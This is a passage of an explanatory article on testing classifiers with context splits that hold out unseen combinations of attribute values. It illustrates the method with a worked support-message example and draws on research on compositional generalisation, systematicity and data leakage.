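# Splitting data by context: testing a classifier on combinations it has not seen

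## Slots, contexts and two ways to divide a dataset

A classifier is a program that sorts items into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam or not spam, or photographs into a hundred bird species. Programmers build it from samples, which are items whose correct class, or label, they already know, rather than writing the sorting rule by hand. A training procedure adjusts the program until its answers on those samples agree with the labels. The goal is a program that is right about items nobody has labelled yet. To estimate how often it will be, programmers keep some of the labelled samples out of training and use them afterwards as a test set.

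Most people pick the test set at random, sample by sample. If the samples vary in a few known attributes, one can instead hold out whole combinations of attribute values, so that the test set contains only combinations absent from training. This measures accuracy on new combinations, which can differ greatly from accuracy on a random test set.

### When a random split is the right one

*Cross-validation*, a guide from the popular Python library scikit-learn, calls testing on the training samples a methodological mistake, because a program that only repeated stored labels would score perfectly and still be useless on new data. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes holding samples back for testing as the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

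However, the textbook condition for a random split is that the samples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that the same process generates each one independently of the others. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for models that make predictions from tables of data, points out that a somewhat weaker condition is enough. The training and test samples only have to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them among one another leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Loosely, any item the classifier is given in use must be one that could just as well have appeared in training.

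Whether that holds depends on the use as well as the data. *Beyond IID* gives the example of two people with the same file of transactions. Alice wants to find past frauds in it for investigators to follow up. Her unlabelled transactions come from the same historical pool as her labelled ones, so she can use a random split. Bob wants to stop frauds as they happen, so he will only judge future transactions. He has to train on earlier transactions and test on later ones, because a random split would make his model look better than it is.

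Other uses call for a split by group. If a classifier will be used at a hospital that contributed no training data, all samples from any one hospital should stay on the same side of the split. Splitting by combination is also a split by group, where each group is the set of samples that share a combination of properties.

### Sixteen kinds of support message

Suppose a company wants to flag urgent support messages from its customers. Each message has two scores from 0 to 3, one for how severe the problem is and one for how much pressure the deadline puts on the customer. A message is urgent when the two scores add up to at least 3. A slightly crooked logo that the company can fix whenever it likes scores 0 on both, while a checkout page that has stopped working an hour before a sale scores 3 on both. The designer of the dataset knows this rule, but the classifier receives only the messages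 and, during training, their labels.

Each message is one *sample*. A *slot* is a property that varies between samples and has a finite list of values. The slots here are severity and deadline pressure. A *context* is a combination of one value from every slot, such as severity 1 with deadline pressure 3. (This is different from a language model's context window, which is the text it can take in at once.) Two slots with four values each give sixteen contexts, ten of which are urgent. With ten differently worded messages for each context, the dataset has 160 messages, 100 of them urgent.

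| | Deadline 0 | Deadline 1 | Deadline 2 | Deadline 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Severity 0** | not urgent | not urgent (test) | not urgent | urgent |
| **Severity 1** | not urgent | not urgent | urgent | urgent (test) |
| **Severity 2** | not urgent (test) | urgent | urgent | urgent |
| **Severity 3** | urgent | urgent | urgent (test) | urgent |

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), who study images in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, call a slot a concept and draw the combinations of two concepts as a grid much like this one. Their models have to name both values, such as the colour and the shape, whereas the support classifier has to give a single label that depends on both. Research on spoken commands also uses the word "slot", for a piece of information that an utterance can supply, such as a destination. *Compositional Generalization in Spoken Language Understanding*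 (2023) tests models on utterances whose set of slot types never occurs in training, so its combinations are of types of information rather than of values, as in the support example.

A *sample split* assigns each message to training or test at random. With the common 80/20 proportion, 128 messages go to training and 32 to the test. Some contexts will usually be missing from the test. The chance that a given context has none of its ten messages there is 128/160 × 127/159 × … × 119/151, or about 10%, so on average one or two contexts are missing, and all sixteen occur on both sides in only about 14% of such splits. But a context is almost never missing from training, because all ten of its messages would have to be among the 32 in the test. The chance of this happening to any of the sixteen contexts is about one in two million. A sample split therefore almost never tests the classifier on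 a new context. Since all ten messages of a context carry the same label, a classifier that only stores which context goes with which label can almost always classify every test message correctly.

Makers of real datasets sometimes check for this. *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* (2026), which studies students who drop out of courses, divides 32,593 enrolments into 22,815 for training and 9,778 for testing. An audit found that all 22 combinations of a course module and a particular run of it appear in both sets. The benchmark's documentation therefore limits the results to new enrolments in a familiar curriculum and does not extend them to unseen modules.

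A *context split* assigns each whole context to either training or testing. In the table, twelve contexts with a total of 120 messages go to training. The four cells marked "test" are *held-out contexts*, which contain the other 40 messages. For example, the training data includes severity 1 with deadline pressures of 0, 1 and 2, and deadline pressure 3 with severities of 0, 2 and 3. It never includes severity 1 with deadline pressure 3, so the classifier has no stored answer for that combination.

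Every individual value in the table's held-out contexts also occurs in training, a condition called *coverage*. Of the 1,820 ways to hold out four of the sixteen contexts, only the four full rows and the four full columns break coverage. Holding out the whole bottom row, for example, would leave the classifier with no training examples of severity 3. A wrong answer could then come from that lack of examples, so the test would no longer isolate how well the classifier handles new combinations. *Compositional generalisation* means correct behaviour on new combinations of parts that each occurred in training.

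Research on language models and parsers applies the same condition in several forms. *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard* (2022) discards any candidate split whose test set contains a symbol missing from training. The spoken-command work keeps utterances with a single slot in the training set, so that a model can learn what each slot means by itself. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) adjusts shared combinations and coverage of parts separately, which is sensible because a split can fail on either one alone.

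The context split is not always the better test. The split determines which form of generalisation an evaluation measures (*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, 2026), and Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, choose between splits by asking what will be new when the model is in use. A model can train on a patient's earlier brain recordings if it will be used to read that patient's later ones, but a model for new patients should be tested on patients who are not in its training data. By the same reasoning, a company should use a sample split if its future messages will fall into the same sixteen contexts in the same proportions. It needs a context split if it expects combinations that its labelled messages lack, or if it wants to know whether the classifier has learned anything like the rule.

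### Many samples, few contexts

Coverage depends on which combinations appear in training, not on how many data points each one has. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) make this distinction explicit for rules of this kind in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. In an illustration from their 2025 work, eight combinations of two concepts, each shown in 8 positions and 12 rotations, yield 768 different training images, but these count as only eight cases when the question is about new combinations.

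Medical data raise the same difficulty. Baygin and colleagues count 600 short segments of brain recording from 30 people as 30 independent units for any claim about new people. Similarly, ten thousand images from three clinics provide only three tests of how a model performs in a new clinic. Repeating a random split many times does not help, because the scores may agree closely and still all estimate the wrong quantity.

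This is why the choice of split matters most when data are few. A small dataset holds few contexts, however many samples each one has, and a few contexts are easy to memorise and fit many different rules. If the company had labelled messages only from the four contexts in which severity and deadline pressure are equal, severity alone would predict every label. A thousand more messages from those contexts would teach a classifier a great deal about how customers phrase things, but would not show that the deadline matters.

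The test score can also be coarse. The 40 test messages come from only four held-out contexts, so if the classifier treats the ten messages in each context alike, only five scores are possible, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points.

In few-shot work, where a classifier trains on few labelled examples, the total number of examples therefore leaves out the most important information, which is how they are spread across contexts. A set of 24 labelled messages could contain two from each of twelve contexts or eight from each of three, but only the first arrangement can cover all the values of both slots.

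### Systematicity

The interest in new combinations comes from an argument about the human mind. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) argued against connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple units passing signals to one another. The paper contrasts native speakers with people who learn a language from a phrase book. Someone using a phrase book can learn any entry without the rest, and so might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A native speaker who can say that John loves the girl can always say that the girl loves John too.

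Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and explained it by saying that sentences have parts. A speaker who knows "John", "the girl", "loves" and how to combine them can form both sentences. Thoughts show the same pattern, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that mental representations must have parts too. In their view, nothing in connectionist theory ruled out a network that could represent one of the two thoughts but not the other.

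*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) describes two main replies from critics. Some built specialised networks that were more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn had allowed, and others argued that people are less systematic than the two had claimed. The paper finds the gap between networks and people "smaller than ever before". Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) argue in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that nobody has met the challenge, partly because they read it as a demand for an explanation. In a language with exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, a mind could store the sentences as a list and never make a mistake, but the list would not explain why every such mind has all four sentences and not, say, three. They concede that symbols do not strictly guarantee all four either, since a grammar could allow a particular name only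 in first position. That grammar would be more complicated, though, and somebody would have to justify the complication.

*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) makes the same distinction in its title. A context split tests behavioural systematicity because it measures what a classifier does with new combinations. A good score doesn't show how the classifier represents them.

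*Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning* (Hadley, 1992) did much to turn the philosophical argument into a recipe for test sets. It grades networks by how new their test sentences are. A network is weakly systematic if it can handle new sentences after training in which every word appeared in every position it occupies in the test. This requirement, coverage plus new combinations, is the same as in the support example. A network is strongly systematic if it can handle words in positions where they never appeared in training. Hadley credits children with strong systematicity. For example, a girl at the zoo whose mother points out an otter can soon say that this otter is chasing the other one, though she has never heard "otter" as the subject of a sentence.

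Hadley used the scale to judge a network by St. John and McClelland, who had generated all 2,000 sentences possible with ten nouns and ten verbs in active and passive form and set 250 aside for testing, apparently at random. Any given word fills a given position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. Training would lack the word in that position only if all 200 were among the 250 test sentences, which is almost impossible, so Hadley concluded that the test could show no more than weak systematicity. The test sentences were still new combinations, because each sentence occurred only once and was its own context. A sample split and a context split are the same when each context has only one sample. The support data has ten samples per context, so a random draw will practically never hold out a whole context, and the experimenter has to remove one deliberately.

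## How to build a split in which no combination is shared

A designer can hold out whole contexts only if they know which context each sample belongs to, so most of the work comes before splitting the samples into training and test sets. The steps are the same for messages, images and spoken commands.

1. List the slots and the values each one can take. Only properties that matter to the task belong on the list. For pictures of simple 3D scenes, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, give an example in which an object's size, shape and colour count towards its combination but the colours of the floor and wall do not. In the support data, severity and deadline pressure are slots and the customer's spelling is not.
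2. Write down the context of every sample. This is easy if the designer had the messages written to order. Otherwise somebody has to score each message on both slots, and a wrong score can put a held-out combination into the training data without anyone noticing.
3. Choose the contexts to hold out. Uselis and colleagues use a grid in which two slots have *n* values each, and they keep exactly *k* training combinations for every value, which gives *n* × *k* training contexts. The support table follows this pattern with *n* = 4 and *k* = 3, since every row and every column loses one cell.
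4. Check coverage by counting the training contexts that contain each value. The grid with a fixed *k* always passes. An irregular hold-out may not.
5. Set aside validation data, which the designer will use to choose between versions of the classifier. Ideally these come from contexts that are in neither training nor test.
6. Audit the finished split by listing the contexts that occur on both sides. The list should be empty.

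*Complexity Induction* (2026) follows most of these steps with images of 64 by 64 pixels, each showing one shape. Three shapes and four colours give 12 combinations, and position, size, rotation and shade vary at random within each. One version of the test holds out the red circle and the yellow triangle, and another holds out the green circle and the blue triangle. Using two hold-outs helps guard against a lucky choice, but both leave every coloured rectangle in training, so neither tests a new combination that includes a rectangle.

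The audit has to cover contexts as well as individual items. The learning-analytics benchmark kept each enrolment on one side of the split, which rules out one kind of leak, but all 22 of its course combinations still occur on both sides. Its seven modules and four presentation periods would allow 28 combinations, but only 22 exist in the data, so anyone building a context split from it would have to work without the other six.

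Two contexts can also differ in name only. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* tests models on sequences of operations, and different sequences can produce the same output. For example, reversing a list twice has the same effect as leaving it alone. The paper counts two sequences as equivalent if their outputs agree in at least 1% of cases, and its strictest split keeps each group of equivalent sequences on one side. Similarly, if some of the support company's staff recorded a deadline as "none" and others as "flexible", the company should merge the two values before splitting. Otherwise, the same combination could end up on both sides under different names.

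Coverage is also only a minimum requirement. A value that occurs in a single training context passes the check even if it appears in half of the test examples. The same paper deliberately varies this imbalance, from operations that are equally frequent in training and test to operations that are common in one and rare in the other.

### New samples, new combinations and new values

A sample split is the mildest test, a context split is stricter, and a test on values that never occur in training is stricter still.

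Camposampiero and colleagues compared these levels by training more than 5,000 image models on six datasets. Almost every model was perfect on new images of familiar combinations, and none could properly handle new values. Accuracy on new combinations was mostly in between. The numbers of training images and combinations were the same at every level, so the researchers attribute the differences to how much the test images had in common with the training images.

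A test of new values can be mistaken for a test of new combinations. *PĀŅINI*, a study of robot design (Debnath and Roy Choudhury, 2026), trained a model on robots with three to six legs and one or two segments per leg, then tested it on robots with seven or eight legs and three segments per leg. The error in predicting where the body parts go rose from 0.0002 to 0.043. The study reports this under compositional generalisation, but no training robot had seven legs, eight legs or three segments per leg, so coverage fails on both slots. The result is good evidence that the model performs poorly on larger robots, but it doesn't show how the model would do on a new pairing of familiar values, such as five legs with two segments if training had included each only in other robots.

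New values also vary in how similar they are to the training values. *Not All Splits Are Equal* (2025) tests whether models trained on some categories can predict the attributes of things in dissimilar categories. Performance fell as the training and test categories became less similar in meaning. A score on new values is therefore hard to interpret without some measure of this similarity.

### Three slots

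With two slots, a new combination is a new pair, but with three, a combination can be new even if every pair in it appears in the training data.

Suppose the support company adds a third score, from 0 to 3, for how many people the problem affects. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 contexts, or 640 messages at ten per context. There are 48 pairs of values, 16 for each of the three ways to pick two slots. The designer holds out the 16 contexts whose three scores add up to a multiple of 4 and trains on the other 48. Severity 3 occurs with deadline pressure 0 in four contexts, one for each value of the third score. One of these is in the test and three are in training, and the same split holds for each of the other 47 pairs.

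A classifier could pass this test without learning to tell severity and deadline pressure apart. It could treat "severity 3 with deadline pressure 0" as one of sixteen items and combine that item with the third score. Camposampiero and colleagues call such a representation entangled. A test exposes this weakness only if it contains a pairing of severity and deadline pressure that the training data lacks.

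Holding out a pair means removing every context that contains it from training. For example, the context in which all three scores are 0 shares its severity and deadline pressure with three other contexts, its severity and number of people affected with another three, and its deadline pressure and number of people affected with three more. Holding out all three pairs removes these nine contexts and the original from training, which leaves 54.

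A single test context is a weak test, however. To test each value of each slot once, the designer could use the four contexts in which all three scores are equal. Training can then include only the 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 contexts whose three scores are all different.

| What the designer keeps out of training | Training contexts | Training messages | Pairs still in training (of 48) | Contexts with three new pairs | Contexts with one new pair |
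|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One context | 63 | 630 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| One context and its 3 pairs | 54 | 540 | 45 | 1 | 9 |
| Four contexts | 60 | 600 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Four contexts and their 12 pairs | 24 | 240 | 36 | 4 | 36 |

Holding out the pairs of four contexts reduces the training data from 600 messages to 240. The training data still covers every value, since each occurs in six training contexts. The 36 contexts with one new pair cannot go back into training, but they can serve as a separate, milder test. The method fails if too many contexts are held out. For example, the 16 contexts whose scores add up to a multiple of 4 together contain each of the 48 pairs exactly once, so holding out all their pairs would leave nothing to train on.

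The share of contexts removed from training grows with the number of slots. With four values per slot, keeping every pair in one test context out of training removes 10 of 64 contexts with three slots (16%), 67 of 256 with four (26%) and 1,909 of 4,096 with six (47%).

Camposampiero and colleagues automate the removal. For every pair of slots, their procedure removes from training all samples whose two values both lie in an excluded range, which makes the hold-out block-shaped. One trained model is then enough to test every pair of slots. An older method holds out combinations for one pair at a time and trains a separate model for each, which means 15 models for six slots. The new procedure removed 40% of the data, compared with 10% for the older one, and accuracy on new combinations was 11.6% lower on average. Part of this drop may be due to the smaller training set. The broad ranking of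 the models was the same under both methods, so the new procedure is good enough for comparing models, but its accuracy figures should not be compared with those from the older method.

The stricter hold-out reveals failures that the milder one misses. On two of the six datasets, most models scored close to 100% when the test combinations were new but all their pairs had appeared in training. Most of the same models performed poorly when the pairs were also new.

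### The ATIS and SNIPS utterances

*Compositional Generalization in Spoken Language Understanding* (Ray, Shen and Jin, 2023) applies the idea to two existing collections of requests to voice assistants. ATIS contains requests about flights, and SNIPS covers entertainment, weather and restaurants. For each request, a model has to name the speaker's intent, mark the words that fill a slot, and name the type of each slot. In "show flights to Boston", for example, "Boston" is a destination city.

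The combinations here are of slot types, not values, so "from Boston to Atlanta" and "from Denver to Dallas" belong to the same context. Treating each slot type as a slot with two values, present and absent, puts the utterances in the same form as the support data.

Ray, Shen and Jin started from the standard split of each dataset. They removed from the training set every utterance whose set of slot types also occurs in the standard test set, except single-slot utterances, which they kept to preserve coverage. When a test utterance contained a slot value missing from the training set, such as an unfamiliar city, they replaced it with a random training value of the same type so that unknown words would not add to the errors.

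The rule compares whole sets, so it is the milder kind of hold-out. A test utterance with a departure city, a destination and a date can count as new even if many training utterances have a departure city, a destination and an airline.

The removal cut 75% of the training utterances from ATIS and 86% from SNIPS. The scores below are F1 scores for slots, on a scale from 0 to 100, which combine the share of the model's slot labels that are right with the share of the true slots that it finds. The model is a version of BERT, a language model from 2018 that is very small by current standards, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

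| | ATIS | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Training utterances before removal | 4,978 | 13,784 |
| Training utterances after removal | 1,229 | 1,939 |
| Test utterances in the new split | 496 | 600 |
| Distinct combinations in the new test set | 210 | 201 |
| Distinct combinations in the new training set | 661 | 406 |
| Slot F1 after training on the full standard set | 98.83 | 97.17 |
| Slot F1 after training on the reduced set | 97.46 | 94.11 |

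The score fell by 1.4 points on ATIS and by 3.1 on SNIPS. Ray, Shen and Jin explain the difference by the number of distinct combinations left in training, 661 for ATIS and 406 for SNIPS, while the two test sets have about the same number of combinations. This is plausible, particularly because the reduced SNIPS set did worse despite having more utterances than the reduced ATIS set. But the comparison covers only two datasets, which also differ in subject and in how much the researchers removed.

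They also looked at which words the model relied on. In "play rock from the eighties", it gave more weight to "eighties" than to "play" when it labelled "rock" as a genre. They suspected that the model had learned which slots tend to occur together and was using one to predict the other, which would not work in a new combination. They changed the training to discourage this and joined pairs of training utterances into longer ones with new sets of slots. The score on SNIPS rose from 94.11 to 95.37, so the reduced training set had contained enough information for a better score than ordinary training produced.

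### Equal size and equal difficulty

The drops of 1.4 and 3.1 points have two possible causes. The model trained on the full set had seen the test combinations, but it was also trained on four times as many utterances for ATIS and seven times as many for SNIPS. To separate these causes, one can train another model on a random 1,229 of the 4,978 ATIS utterances and test it on the same 496. This model would have as little training data as the one in the context split, but its data would include many of the test combinations. The gap between these two models would be a much better estimate of how much performance drops because the combinations are new.

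For the support messages, the designer can make the control exact. The context split trains on all 120 messages from the twelve training contexts. The control also trains on 120 messages, with eight from each of those twelve contexts and six from each of the four held-out ones. That leaves four messages in each held-out context that neither classifier has seen, and both take their test on these 16 messages. If the control gets 15 right and the other classifier gets 9, the difference cannot come from the amount of training data. It cannot come from the difficulty of the test messages either, since they are the same ones. (Sixteen messages are few, so in practice the designer would want to write more for these four contexts.)

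Difficulty can mislead as badly as size. In another part of their study, Debnath and Roy Choudhury trained a model to predict a robot arm's motions from sequences of steps such as approach, grasp, lift and place, then tested it on orders of steps that were not in training. Taken at face value, the results suggest that the model did better on the new orders than on those it had trained on. Over five training runs, its error averaged 0.0124 on new orders and 0.0612 on orders from training, and it was lower on the new orders in every run.

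The researchers checked whether the new orders had lower error because their sequences were shorter. The only length on both sides was four steps, and at that length the gap was even wider, with errors of 0.0118 on new orders and 0.1705 on familiar ones. The gap came from a step that rotates a tool about a randomly chosen axis, which is much harder to predict than the other motions. This step appeared in one of the three training templates but in none of the new orders. Sequences with it had an error of 0.1806, and sequences without it had an error of 0.0010. Debnath and Roy Choudhury recommend putting a template with a rotation on the test side as well.

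This case was easy to spot because the result was absurd. If the hard operation had been on the test side instead, the error would have been higher on new orders than on familiar ones, as expected, and the researchers might have had no reason to look further.

The support table has a mild form of the same fault. Messages are hardest to classify when their scores add up to 2 or 3, beside the boundary for urgency. Six of the twelve training contexts are like this, but only one of the four test contexts is. A classifier that places the boundary slightly wrong could therefore do better on the test than in training. The split is more balanced if the test contexts pair severity 1 with deadline pressure 2 and severity 3 with deadline pressure 3, instead of the other way round. Five of the twelve training contexts and two of the four test contexts are then beside the boundary, and each row and column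 still loses exactly one cell. A more thorough remedy is to repeat the experiment with four different hold-outs, so that each of the sixteen contexts is in the test once.

### Choosing a version of the classifier

A training run produces many versions of a classifier, typically one after each pass through the data. The designer usually keeps the version with the best score on a validation set.

*Complexity Induction* splits the images from its ten training combinations into 80% for training and 20% for validation. Camposampiero and colleagues likewise set aside 10% of their training data for validation. Both keep the test combinations out of validation, but their validation scores then come from a sample split, so the designer cannot use them to tell a version that has learned the rule from one that has memorised the training contexts.

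At the other extreme, one can select models on the test set itself. Uselis and colleagues do this openly to give their models the best possible chance, which makes any remaining failure more convincing. But a high score is then a best case that nobody could count on in practice, where the right answers for new combinations are unknown.

Choosing a version of the classifier by its test score can greatly inflate that score when there are few held-out contexts. Suppose each version of the support classifier guesses one label for each of the four held-out contexts. One version in 16 will get all four right by chance. Among 50 independent versions, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 1 − (15/16)^50, or about 96%. Successive versions from one training run resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but the selected score could still be far too high.

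*Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (Duneau, 2025) compares several schemes between these extremes. The models read short stories about people moving between rooms and answer questions such as whether Bill is in the kitchen. Scheme V draws its validation stories from the same distribution as training, and scheme C draws them from the same distribution as the test. Scheme A keeps only the harder part of V, and scheme B keeps a more manageable part of C. Scheme AB combines A with B, and scheme All combines V with C.

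The combined schemes make it possible to reward versions that do about equally well on both kinds of story. To compute the score, Duneau multiplies accuracy on familiar stories by 1 minus twice the drop in accuracy on new ones. A version with 95% on familiar stories and 65% on new ones gets 0.95 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.38. A version with 85% and 80% scores higher, at 0.85 × (1 − 0.1), or about 0.77.

Duneau tried the schemes on five divisions of the data. With scheme V, the best version or one very close to it was reliably among the top 4%, but too many others had similar scores to identify it using V alone. The combined schemes left fewer candidates and tended to avoid versions that did much worse on the test than in training. But their estimates were noisy, probably because the validation sets were small, and they led to a good version in only three of the five divisions. Duneau therefore suggests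 using AB to reduce the number of candidates and a further validation set to make the final choice.

This is modest support for special validation data, and it comes from tests on longer stories rather than on new combinations of values. Camposampiero and colleagues tested selection methods designed for new combinations, and none did better than ordinary validation on familiar combinations. A specially designed validation set is therefore unlikely to improve a classifier much.

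If the designer wants to validate on new combinations, the validation contexts have to be different from the test contexts. Otherwise the choice of version depends on the test contexts, even if the individual messages are different. In the support table, the four contexts in which severity and deadline pressure are equal can serve for validation, since none of them is in the test. Every value still occurs in two of the eight remaining training contexts. These contexts are also connected, meaning that a chain of contexts with shared values links any two slot values. Setting aside the validation contexts reduces the training data by a third, from 120 messages to 80. After choosing a training method and a number of passes through the data, the designer can train a final classifier on all twelve contexts, including the 40 messages used for validation.

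## What success and failure on held-out contexts show

People use context splits mainly to rule out memorisation. The argument goes like this:

1. A classifier that memorises stores a label for each training context and repeats it whenever that context comes up again.
2. A held-out context never occurred in training, so such a classifier has no label stored for it and has to guess.
3. Over a reasonable number of held-out contexts, guessing does about as well as some simple baseline, such as always giving the most common label.
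4. A classifier that clearly beats this baseline must therefore use something that the training contexts and the held-out contexts have in common.

The argument is sound, but its conclusion is modest, because the contexts could share the full rule, a single slot value or only a loose resemblance. The argument also doesn't work in reverse, so a low score doesn't show that a classifier has memorised its training contexts.

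### Four classifiers on the support messages

Suppose four simple classifiers receive the severity and deadline scores directly, so the wording of the messages doesn't affect their results.

The first is a lookup table, which stores the label of every training context and labels any other context "urgent". The second labels every context "urgent". The third uses only deadline pressure and labels a message "urgent" if the value is 2 or 3. No other single-slot rule does better over the sixteen contexts. The fourth is the true rule, which labels a message "urgent" if its slot values sum to at least 3. This is an *additive rule*, meaning a context's score is the sum of one contribution from each slot value.

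| Classifier | Sample split | Context split with the original 4 held-out contexts | Each of the 16 contexts held out once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 100% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Always "urgent" | 62.5% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Deadline pressure of 2 or 3 | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Sum of at least 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The sample-split figures are averages over many random splits. The last column combines four context splits with different hold-outs.

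The lookup table and the additive rule both score 100% on the sample split, so their scores there don't distinguish them. On the context split, the lookup table does no better than the classifier that always gives the same answer, as expected from the argument.

It is good practice to try any test for memorisation on a learner known to memorise. Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, did this for a different kind of evidence, the order in which a learner learns facts about verbs. An earlier study had concluded that the language model GPT-2 learns classes of verbs before it learns how individual verbs are used. Houghton and Kapatsinski applied the same criteria to simulated learners that keep statistics for each verb and share nothing between verbs. One of these learners appeared to learn classes first in 85% of runs.

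The criteria produced this result. A difference between classes counted if it was consistent, however small, but a difference within a class counted only above a fixed size. These learners would have failed a test on new verbs, because they would have had no statistics to use.

### Repeated purchases

A lookup table is an extreme case. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, Gupta (2026) measured how much ordinary classifiers gain from repetition, using 1.26 million purchase lines published by two US states. The task is to assign each line a code from a standard list of goods and services. A line might be an abbreviated description of a pack of batteries. Public bodies buy the same things repeatedly, so with a random split, about 61% of the test lines in each state's data had an item text that also occurred in training.

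Gupta compared the random split with one that keeps all lines with the same text on the same side of the split. This groups lines by item description rather than by combination of slot values, so the study measures the effect of repeated text and does not directly test new combinations. Gupta made 24 comparisons, covering three simple text classifiers, two states and four levels of detail in the codes. The random split overstated accuracy in all 24, by 0.8 to 8.6 percentage points.

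The figures below are for California at the most detailed level. The first two score columns split the random test set into lines whose text appeared in training and lines whose text did not.

| Classifier | Random split, seen text | Random split, new text | Random split, all lines | Grouped split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest class average | 28.7% | 15.7% | 23.3% | 21.9% |
| Naive Bayes (word statistics) | 56.0% | 31.9% | 45.9% | 40.8% |
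| Nearest neighbour | 53.0% | 29.2% | 43.0% | 34.5% |
| Fine-tuned transformer | 54.0% | 29.6% | 43.8% | 40.4% |

The nearest-neighbour classifier copies the code of the most similar training line, so when a test item is repeated in the training data, it can copy that item's code. Its score fell the most when Gupta kept the groups together. The score of a baseline that always gives the most common code hardly changed, because that baseline doesn't use the text.

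The gap between seen and new text is much wider than the overstatement. For naive Bayes, the gap is 24 points, while the two splits differ by 5. One probable reason is that the new lines in a random test set are mostly one-off purchases, because anything bought often will have a copy in training. One-off purchases may be harder to code for reasons unrelated to being new. The grouped test set also includes items bought many times. Gupta adds that grouping leaves near-duplicates in place and makes the training data more varied. The 24-point gap is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of newness alone.

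Repetition can also hide which of two models is better. On Washington's data, the nearest-neighbour classifier scored 87.5% with the random split and a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, scored 87.1%. With the grouped split, the transformer led by 83.0% to 79.5%, an advantage the random split did not show.

Gupta also reports results from actual use at three organisations, where reviewers accepted 32.4% of 1,084 codes suggested for items without an earlier match. That is close to the 31.9% that naive Bayes scored on new text in California. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck, since acceptance varied by about nine points between organisations. The product also belongs to Gupta's own company.

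Random splits can overestimate performance even when no items are repeated. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) compared several kinds of split with fresh samples from similar sources on seven language tasks. Random splits overestimated performance on all seven. For example, when a model had to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, its error was 80% lower than that of random guessing on a random split, but only 45% lower on fresh samples.

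Søgaard and colleagues also built splits that made the training and test texts as different as they could. On four of the seven tasks, models still scored higher on these splits than on fresh samples. A score on a context split is likewise not a forecast of accuracy in use, because the split isolates only one way in which future data may be new. Future messages can also differ in vocabulary, topic and date.

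### A perfect score from one slot

The third row of the table of four classifiers shows that a classifier can succeed on held-out contexts without using severity. The deadline rule gets every held-out message right because the two urgent held-out contexts have deadline pressures of 2 and 3, and the other two have 0 and 1. The better-balanced hold-out, which pairs severity 1 with deadline pressure 2 and severity 3 with deadline pressure 3, has the same weakness.

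A classifier that judged urgency by the deadline alone would be wrong about four of the twelve training contexts, and this would show in its training accuracy. But a classifier could memorise those twelve contexts and judge any new one by its deadline. It would then score 100% in training, on the sample split and on the context split. Its success on the context split would still rule out pure memorisation, because it does use something the contexts share, but it would not have learned the rule for urgency.

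Simple baselines can reveal this kind of shortcut. One is the best rule for each slot alone. Another is a nearest-neighbour baseline, which labels a held-out context from the most similar training contexts. For the support data, it can take a vote among the training contexts that differ by one point in one score. The designer should list the results context by context, because an average can hide which cases a shortcut gets right.

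The table below does this for the original hold-out and a revised one. The revised hold-out uses deadline pressure 2 instead of 1 at severity 0, and deadline pressure 1 instead of 2 at severity 3.

| Held-out context | Correct label | Always "urgent" | Deadline 2 or 3 | Severity 2 or 3 | Vote of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 1, deadline 3 (both) | urgent | right | right | wrong | right |
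| Severity 2, deadline 0 (both) | not urgent | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| Severity 0, deadline 1 (original) | not urgent | wrong | right | right | right |
| Severity 3, deadline 2 (original) | urgent | right | right | right | right |
| Severity 0, deadline 2 (revised) | not urgent | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| Severity 3, deadline 1 (revised) | urgent | right | wrong | right | right |
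| **Score on the original hold-out** | | 50% | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| **Score on the revised hold-out** | | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The two hold-outs have the same size and label balance, and both satisfy coverage. A score of 100% means much more on the revised one, because every shortcut in the table gets only half of its contexts right. The designer can find such a hold-out before training, since computing these baselines takes only the slot values and labels.

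Holding out each context once, which also addresses unequal difficulty, helps here too. Over all sixteen contexts, a rule that uses only one slot can score at most 75%, so that is the score a classifier has to beat. A classifier that scores 70% does better than the 62.5% from always giving the same answer, but it may still be using only one slot.

### The dispute over lexical memorisation

The same problem led to a dispute in research on word pairs, where the task is to decide whether one word entails another, most often because the first is a kind of the second, as with "cat" and "animal". Each pair has two slots, one for each word, and is its own context, like the sentences that Hadley examined. A random split of the pairs is therefore already a context split, and most test pairs combine words that also occur in training pairs.

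In *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (2015), Levy, Remus and colleagues tested a single-slot baseline, which used only the second word of each pair, on five datasets of this kind. On BLESS, which has 14,547 pairs, the baseline reached an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1, and adding information about how the words are used in text did not improve it. On the other four datasets, adding this information raised the score by between 0.07 and 0.16.

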